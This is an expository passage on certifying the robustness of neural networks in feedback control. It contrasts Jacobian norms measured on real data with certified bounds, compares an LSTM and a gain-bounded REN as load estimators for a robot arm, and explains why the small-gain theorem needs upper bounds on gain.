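Khromov and Singh argue that the largest Jacobian norm on real data describes a network's behaviour better than a certified bound does. In their 2023 experiments on ResNet50, a large image classifier, the product of layer norms exceeded the largest sampled Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. They also searched for higher values in a smaller classifier by mixing the 1,000 images with the largest norms, but the typical norm rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but it does not cover inputs from an attacker or a faulty sensor.

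Real disturbances also tend to have more structure than random noise. Schulze and colleagues tested two load estimators for a robot arm, an LSTM and a REN whose gain is guaranteed to be at most 0.5, with the same low-pass filter in front of each. Together, the filter and the guarantee keep the REN's long-run response to a 5 Hz disturbance to at most about 7% of the disturbance's size. The LSTM has no such guarantee, and its response peaked near 5 Hz in tests on recorded robot data.

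With disturbances added at 5 and 10 Hz while the arm picked up and moved weights, the LSTM's velocity error rose from 149% to 665% of the error of a controller with no learned correction. The REN's rose from 88% to 116%. Without the disturbances, the LSTM had the smaller position error, 45% against 78%, so position accuracy under normal conditions did not reveal the problem. The LSTM's error rose this much at two ordinary frequencies, without any search for the worst input.

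A safety certificate must cover the worst case, even if it is rare. In a feedback loop, the network's output affects its later inputs. Disturbances that the loop amplifies grow with each pass while the others fade, so the inputs can shift towards those to which the loop is most sensitive. The small-gain theorem rules out this growth if the gain of the network times the gain of the machine it controls is below 1.

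The theorem needs upper bounds on both gains. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (2026) points out that finite simulations typically give only lower bounds, which are not enough for a certificate. Suppose the REN with a guaranteed gain of 10 controls a machine with a gain of 0.11. The REN's observed gain of 8.8 gives a product of 0.97, which suggests that the loop is stable. But the guaranteed gain gives 1.1, so the theorem does not establish stability. For it to do so with this guarantee, the machine's gain would have to be below 0.1.
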